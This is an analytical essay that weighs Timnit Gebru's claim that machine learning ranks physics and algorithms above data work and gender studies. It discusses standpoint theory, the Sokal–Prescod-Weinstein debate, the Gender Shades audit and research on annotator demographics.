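So the subjects that scholars of race and gender study were nearly absent from these papers. However, neither team counted what the papers had taken from physics, and people can ignore a subject without looking down on those who study it. There are also signs of change. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists ten popular values drawn from 100 abstracts, including fairness and ethics as well as implications for society. Those abstracts came from several parts of computing, so one can't compare them directly with Birhane's papers.

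Research on how academics see their own fields is suggestive at most. For a 2015 paper in Science, Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 academics in 30 disciplines at American universities. Fields whose members thought success depended more on raw brilliance tended to have a smaller share of women among their new doctorates. Physics scored high on belief in brilliance, which might help explain its prestige among computer scientists. But people answered about their own discipline, so the survey doesn't show how they ranked others. Philosophy also scored higher than physics, yet machine learning researchers don't obviously value philosophers more than physicists.

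Engineers also have an obvious reason to take an interest in physics, because it supplies mathematics they can use. The central idea of diffusion models, which generate images, comes from thermodynamics. Scholars of gender produce less that an engineer can put straight into a program. The exception is again the audit that drew on Crenshaw, which became one of the best-known papers on fairness in machine learning. Engineers were evidently willing to learn from race and gender studies when the lesson was presented as a table of numbers, though it took two researchers who knew both fields to present it that way.

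### Other reasons for the ranking

Gebru blames both rankings on the view from nowhere. A simpler explanation is that researchers give credit for work that is hard to do, easy to check and useful to many other people. Even researchers with no theory of objectivity would then prefer a new learning method to 10,000 labelled pictures of cars. Far fewer people could have invented the method than could have labelled the pictures. A reviewer can see at once that a score has risen from 87 to 90 per cent. Other teams can use the method on tumour scans or Tigrinya text, whereas the labels are useful only for work on cars.

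The organisers of the NeurIPS track give good evidence for the part about checking. The 2025 chairs wrote that a dataset paper is seldom technically incorrect, and that judging its merit can be "highly subjective". A dataset for a small research area might be as valuable as one for a popular problem, but that value can't be read from a score. The chairs thought this made reviewers' marks higher and more tightly bunched than in the main programme. They therefore asked senior reviewers to rank the papers and to explain in detail the merits of any that scored below the track's average. NeurIPS later repeated that algorithms come with performance measures, while the value of a dataset depends on the research it makes possible.

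Usefulness also accounts for the exceptions. Gebru's doctoral supervisor, Fei-Fei Li, led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. It made Li famous because so many researchers used it, which is hard to explain if the field simply looks down on data. The fame went to the researchers who designed the collection, while the people who labelled the pictures through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, stayed anonymous. Gebru could point to this in reply, but the simpler explanation predicts it too, since almost anyone can do the labelling.

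Much of the evidence fits both accounts equally well. Annotators' low wages could come from a belief that they know nothing special or from a large supply of people willing to do the job. The emphasis on performance in the papers Birhane studied could come from faith in objective measurement or from reviewers' need for something they can check. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which they predict different things.

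One result from the Google interviews favours the simpler explanation. Sambasivan and colleagues found that their interviewees understood the importance of good data and cared deeply about the vulnerable people their systems would affect, but neglected data because of deadlines, clients and careers.

The growth of the NeurIPS track supports the same conclusion. Submissions to it roughly quadrupled between 2021 and 2025, while those to the main programme slightly more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. Researchers are unlikely to have changed their minds about objectivity that fast, but they did have a new place to publish. The boom in language models must have contributed too, since every new model needs testing.

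But the simpler explanation doesn't easily account for another case from the interviews. A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team then learned that most of the past attacks were missing from its data. The patrollers' knowledge was scarce and useful, so if the simpler explanation were right, the team should have valued it from the start. The case was not unusual, as 43.4 per cent of the interviewees had experienced a cascade that began when engineers had to interpret data from a subject they didn't know well. Several did work with specialists, but mostly brought them in to collect data or sort out problems. The simpler explanation could still hold if engineers didn't realise what they were missing, but that is very close to Gebru's own complaint.

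The missing details about annotators are also hard to explain by cost. Of the 63 papers that relied on human annotation, 40 described the kind of annotators used, such as students or hired online workers. Adding the annotators' demographics would have taken a few questions and one more sentence, yet 58 papers left them out. The omission makes sense if the researchers believed that any careful person would give the same label. Scheuerman and colleagues found other signs of this belief. Researchers often treated annotators' judgement as a source of error to control, even where people disagreed because the categories were subtle. The makers of PASCAL VOC, a benchmark for recognising objects, called their pictures "unbiased" because people had taken them for personal reasons and not for research. But personal photographs reflect what people choose to photograph, and probably include far more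 birthday parties than night shifts.

This is the best evidence for Gebru's claim that a belief in standpoint-free data played a part, but it is indirect. The authors may have left out the demographics only because no reviewer asked for them. A proper test would be to ask researchers how far they think results depend on who does the research, and then check whether those who answer "not at all" give the least credit to data work.

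NeurIPS has accidentally set up a rougher test. Since 2025 it has required authors to describe their datasets in a standard format called Croissant, which has an extra section on how people collected the data and what biases it may have. That section was optional in 2025, and few authors filled it in. For 2026 NeurIPS asked everyone who submitted a dataset to complete it. If most of the answers are careful and specific, authors probably left the section blank in 2025 more because of what reviewers wanted than because of what they themselves believed about objectivity.

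## How the lectures were received, and whether a researcher's position matters

The lectures drew hardly any public response. No campus newspaper report or published criticism of any of the three has come to light. Critics would have had little to work with, since no recording is public. The UMass Amherst lecture had the broadest backing. The equity office and the computing college co-hosted it, and three other colleges, two social science institutes and the office for faculty development co-sponsored it. According to the programme, the dean of computing was to introduce Gebru. This backing shows that administrators thought the topic deserved an annual lecture, but not that they agreed with her.

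Natalie Araujo Melo of Northwestern University wrote about the phrase itself in *The Hierarchy of Knowledge*, her paper on Gebru's 2020 keynote, prepared for the April 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association. Melo draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the West treats one kind of human being, whom she calls "Man", as if he were all of humanity. In Melo's account, Man is white and Western, among other things, and disciplines that take their values from him tend to reject other ways of knowing. Melo traces how Gebru learned computing's values and came to conclude that there is a hierarchy. Gebru criticizes a view from nowhere, while Wynter holds that the view always belonged to somebody in particular. Because Melo is interpreting a speech, her paper doesn't establish whether Gebru was right about computing.

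Gebru's wider work has had much more recognition. In September 2026 she was one of four winners of the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize often called the alternative Nobel. Right Livelihood praised her for "digital technology rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency" (*2026 Announcement*, 2026). The citation doesn't mention the lectures, and lived experience doesn't come up in their abstract. But the award and the lectures share the assumption that it matters who does the research, which many scientists would dispute.

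### What position could change

Almost everybody accepts a modest version of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of car mechanics, who are better placed than drivers to know what is wrong with a car. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less obvious example from Terri Elliot. One visitor walks up to a building and sees the entrance. Another, in a wheelchair, sees that the same entrance has a flight of stairs and no ramp, which the first visitor had no reason to notice.

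Standpoint theorists also argue that people in a weak position have to understand those above them to get by, while the powerful can manage without understanding anyone below. Māori had to learn English under colonial rule, but the colonists did not have to learn Māori. Similarly, an annotator must master the designer's categories to get paid, but the designer never has to find out how the annotator would have described the picture.

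These theorists distinguish a perspective, which everyone has, from a standpoint, which people achieve by working out together how their situation came about, usually in a political struggle. They think the advantage comes from having a standpoint, not automatically from being poor, Black or female. Outsiders can help people achieve one. So a Black engineer doesn't understand bias in face recognition just by being Black, and a white engineer can learn about it. This answers a common caricature of the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If a marginalised person turns out to have no special insight, a defender can always say that they haven't yet achieved the standpoint.

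According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complete theory has to specify, among other things, whose perspective is better, on which subjects, compared with whose, and why. Gebru does none of this in her abstract. A defensible version for machine learning would make the fairly narrow claim that the people a system sorts, and those who label its data, are better placed than its designers to notice certain kinds of failure.

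A sceptic can accept all of that and reply that noticing a failure is different from showing that it is real. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream may explain why he had the idea, but it isn't evidence that benzene is a ring. On this view, standpoint theorists have confused where a question comes from with what makes an answer true.

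The philosopher Helen Longino gives the best reply. She argues that background assumptions "play a role in confirmation as well as in discovery". Evidence supports a conclusion only given assumptions about what would count as evidence, and these may be the shared, unnoticed assumptions that worried Harding. This probably matters more in some sciences than in others.

### The dispute over physics

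Physics, which Gebru says machine learning overvalues, is the hardest case for anyone who thinks a researcher's position matters. In *Making Black Women Scientists under White Empiricism* (2020), the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein argues that race affects what physicists come to know, although the laws of physics are the same for everyone. She uses "white empiricism" to mean a double standard by which physicists treat only white people, especially white men, as capable of objectivity.

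Prescod-Weinstein's main example is string theory, which tries to combine gravity and quantum mechanics and needs extra dimensions that nobody has observed. When the Large Hadron Collider found none of the new particles that string theorists had hoped for, some of them suggested relaxing the demand for experimental evidence. Hardly anyone asked whether the theory was stuck because the people working on it were too much alike. Meanwhile, Black students who report a racist incident are asked "Are you sure it happened?" and begin to wonder what their colleagues think of their science. When Prescod-Weinstein wrote, fewer than a hundred Black American women had ever earned a doctorate in physics or astronomy, and only about six of them had done so in high energy theory, the most prestigious field.

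Alan Sokal, a physicist known for getting a parody of postmodern scholarship published in a journal in 1996, criticises Prescod-Weinstein's paper in *"White Empiricism" and "The Racialization of Epistemology in Physics"* (2023). He begins with its appeal to Einstein. Prescod-Weinstein reasons that because general relativity favours no frame of reference, Black women must have an equal claim to objectivity. Sokal answers that a frame of reference is a state of motion, and that the "observer" on Einstein's train could be a machine. He agrees that people of any race or sex can do physics, but he is clearly right that relativity has nothing to do with it.

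He also has a simpler explanation for string theory's troubles, which is that the problem is extraordinarily difficult. Physicists expect gravity to unite with the other forces at about a thousand trillion times the energy the collider can reach, and changing who works on the theory would not close that gap.

The most useful part of Sokal's article is its distinction between two claims. The first is that science loses ideas whenever it drives away a talented person. The second is that science loses ideas of a distinctive kind when it drives away people from a particular group. Sokal accepts the first for every science. He accepts the second for parts of social science, because researchers' lives can bear directly on what they study. For physics he allows at most a very weak version, in which a more varied community of string theorists might have been less prone to groupthink. Physicists do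 work in very different ways, but he thinks individual temperament explains far more of this variation than social background does.

Sokal's and Prescod-Weinstein's positions are closer than Sokal's tone suggests. Prescod-Weinstein concedes that Black women have no natural advantage in discovering physical laws. She claims that social forces affect "which parts of the universe we understand", and she doesn't name a physical result that physicists missed or got wrong for this reason.

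Sokal's own best-known example is weak, however. The University of Göttingen refused the mathematician Emmy Noether a lectureship in 1915 because she was a woman. Sokal calls this a grave injustice but says its effect on knowledge was "nil", since mathematicians recognised her work at once. But Noether kept working after she was refused. Women who gave up left no theorems to recognise, so we can't judge from her career how much mathematics lost from such refusals.

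Sokal's concession about social science helps Gebru's case. Some machine learning, such as the search for a training method that works on any data, resembles physics. But a program that translates greetings, ranks job applicants or guesses a stranger's gender deals with people, so the researcher's life may well be relevant to that work.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades*, the audit that Buolamwini and Gebru published in 2018, is a good example of the difference between asking a question and testing the answer. Buolamwini had a personal reason to ask, because as a student at MIT she had worked with face software that failed to detect her until she put on a white mask.

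She and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each for gender and skin type, and ran them through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. IBM's program got the gender wrong for 12.1 per cent of the faces and Microsoft's for 6.3 per cent. The averages hid large differences:

| Group | Share of the faces | IBM's errors | Microsoft's errors |
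|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

These errors would have been harder to see with an older benchmark. In IJB-A, a set of faces that researchers were using at the time, only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women and 59.4 per cent were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's program had made errors at the same rate for each group, its average error rate on IJB-A would have been about 5 per cent instead of 12. Its makers would have had less reason to look for a problem, even though the program would have been just as bad for darker-skinned women.

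SESP Magazine (2022), from Northwestern's school of education, writes that lighter-skinned men got near-perfect results because the benchmarks were overwhelmingly white. This conflates the benchmarks with the training data. An unbalanced benchmark hides errors, but the errors themselves probably came in large part from the pictures the companies used to train their programs, which Buolamwini and Gebru could not see.

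Buolamwini's experience helps to explain why she asked the question, but it did not affect the count. Anyone could have sent the same photographs to the same programs and got the same results, and Microsoft's engineers could act on those results whatever their skin colour. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test on an updated version of Microsoft's program, its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 per cent.

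So far this favours the sceptic, but somebody had to choose the rows of the table before anyone could count. Buolamwini and Gebru used a six-step scale of skin types from dermatology, divided in half, and two genders because the programs did. The table therefore can't count errors made on people who are neither men nor women. Researchers with different lives might have divided people differently, and their numbers would have been just as accurate. Longino's point holds here, since a team that thought one average was enough would have confirmed that IBM's program worked reasonably well.

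### If every view is partial

Anyone who criticises bias while denying that impartiality is possible faces what the philosopher Louise Antony called the bias paradox. *The bias paradox* explains that feminist critics reject the idea of impartial objectivity but also insist that women's oppression is real. Without impartiality, even as an ideal, it is hard to see by what standard the oppressor's account is worse than anyone else's. Gebru's remark that there is no such thing as objectivity exposes her to this objection.

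Antony's own solution was to treat the question as empirical. Some biases help people find the truth and others hinder them, and we learn which do which from their results. A preference for simple theories is a bias, and mostly a helpful one. Relying on a collection of faces with very few darker-skinned women is a bad bias in a program sold for use on everybody, and the audit measured how bad. To show this, Gebru needs a test that both sides accept, but not a view from nowhere.

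The answer works well when labels can be checked against a fact, such as whether a pickup truck is a Ford. But whether a comment is offensive depends on how people react to it, and annotators react differently. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens collected 45,000 judgements from 1,484 people, chosen to match the American population in sex, age and race. The tasks included rating how offensive or polite a text was. People's backgrounds, including their education as well as the more obvious categories, made a significant difference to their answers.

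Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues got a more sobering result the same year, in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. Giving a model information about annotators' backgrounds made it no better at predicting how a particular person would label toxic comments. Both findings can be true, because two groups can differ on average and still overlap a great deal. Sokal says roughly this about physicists, and it also fits the standpoint theorists' view that belonging to a group doesn't guarantee any particular insight. A company that hires one annotator to represent each group will therefore learn very little.

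Hiring more of them helps only if the company also thinks about how to combine their answers. Suppose ten people label a comment that insults a minority, and only the two who belong to that minority mark it as offensive. A majority vote records the comment as harmless, and the model learns that. None of the ten has made a mistake, so more labelling won't solve the problem. Somebody has to decide whether "offensive" means offensive to most people or to the people the comment is about.

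### Who speaks for whom

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a different kind of criticism in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*. He accepts standpoint theory and thinks its core claims are close to common sense, but he objects to how people act on them. In his experience, people who say "listen to the most affected" seldom contact people in refugee camps, for example. They usually defer to whoever in the room belongs to the right category, regardless of what that person has been through.

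Táíwò's example is a journalist called Helen, who offered to give him a story because he is Black and she isn't. Neither had lived in the kind of poor community she had in mind. Táíwò was a professor whose parents had entered the United States as skilled workers, and the advantages that followed helped put him in a position to receive such an offer. He writes that he and Helen probably wouldn't have been on the phone if he had grown up in that community. He calls the general problem "elite capture", meaning that the most advantaged members of a group control its agenda and resources.

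The objection has some force against Gebru's side of her argument with LeCun. She asked him to listen to people from marginalised communities, but both of them held senior research jobs at large technology companies, and no annotator took part. It has less force against DAIR. The Harvard Crimson reported that Gebru, speaking at Radcliffe, told universities to "pass the mic and pass the resources". Táíwò thinks passing the mic is often a good idea but a bad general rule. Passing the resources is much closer to what he recommends.

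His model is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in 2014. Within a month residents were complaining about discoloured, smelly water. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents then worked with scientists who had laboratories, and handed out sample kits to their neighbours. Together they showed that the report was wrong. Residents knew from living in Flint that something was the matter, and chemical tests proved it was lead, so neither group had to defer to the other.

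Meron Estifanos, the refugee advocate on DAIR's staff, keeps working with people who have other skills, so her arrangement with DAIR looks more like Flint than like Helen's offer. DAIR still has to choose whom to hire, and an advocate for refugees may not see things as most refugees do. Bueter (2024) argues for the same combination in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, saying that science needs people from different social positions to correct its blind spots, but that their presence does little good unless institutions also change so that others take them seriously.

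### The success of general models

Gebru claimed that the hierarchy "limits the field", but the field did not look very limited by late 2026. General models, which she opposes in favour of working "context by context", were proving famous mathematical conjectures and finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. If neglecting data work and gender studies had severely limited machine learning, one would expect weaker results.

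A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model can do a particular job well. To find out, people who know the job have to set the tasks and mark the answers, which is close to the data work that Gebru says the field undervalues. But these people have practical knowledge of a job, like a mechanic's knowledge of cars, so this doesn't support her claims about the knowledge of marginalised people.

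Progress alone is also not proof that the hierarchy did no harm, since nobody knows how good the models would be if the field had always rewarded data work. Companies began to pay well for some kinds of annotation, so part of the success may come from doing what Gebru wanted. Still, if she meant that the hierarchy would keep researchers from building very capable systems, the evidence is against her.

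She may well have meant instead that the field doesn't see certain people's problems and harms them. Her May 2022 talk at Stanford supports this reading. Stanford HAI reported that two weeks before she left Google, she hired a colleague from Morocco, who told people at the company how his government used social media to harass journalists and other citizens, but nothing changed. She also described about 200 moderators near Nairobi who watched violent videos for a Meta contractor, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. A model that proves theorems doesn't help either group. Systems have also continued to harm the people they sort. In May 2026, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reported that hiring algorithms already in use can produce racial bias.

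This is the better reading of her claim, but it has two weaknesses. First, the Moroccan case is at least as much about power as about knowledge. Google employed someone who understood the problem and was eager to explain it. His colleagues may have discounted what he knew, as Gebru's theory would predict, or they may have believed him and had other priorities. Better representation among researchers would help much more if they discounted his knowledge than if they had other priorities.

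The other weakness is that general models may serve neglected people better than specialised ones do. A Tigrinya speaker with a mediocre general model is better off than one waiting for a specialised model that nobody has paid for. Gebru could answer that the general model's makers will never find out what it gets wrong in Tigrinya unless they employ people who speak it. That is true, but the makers could employ Tigrinya speakers and still build general models.
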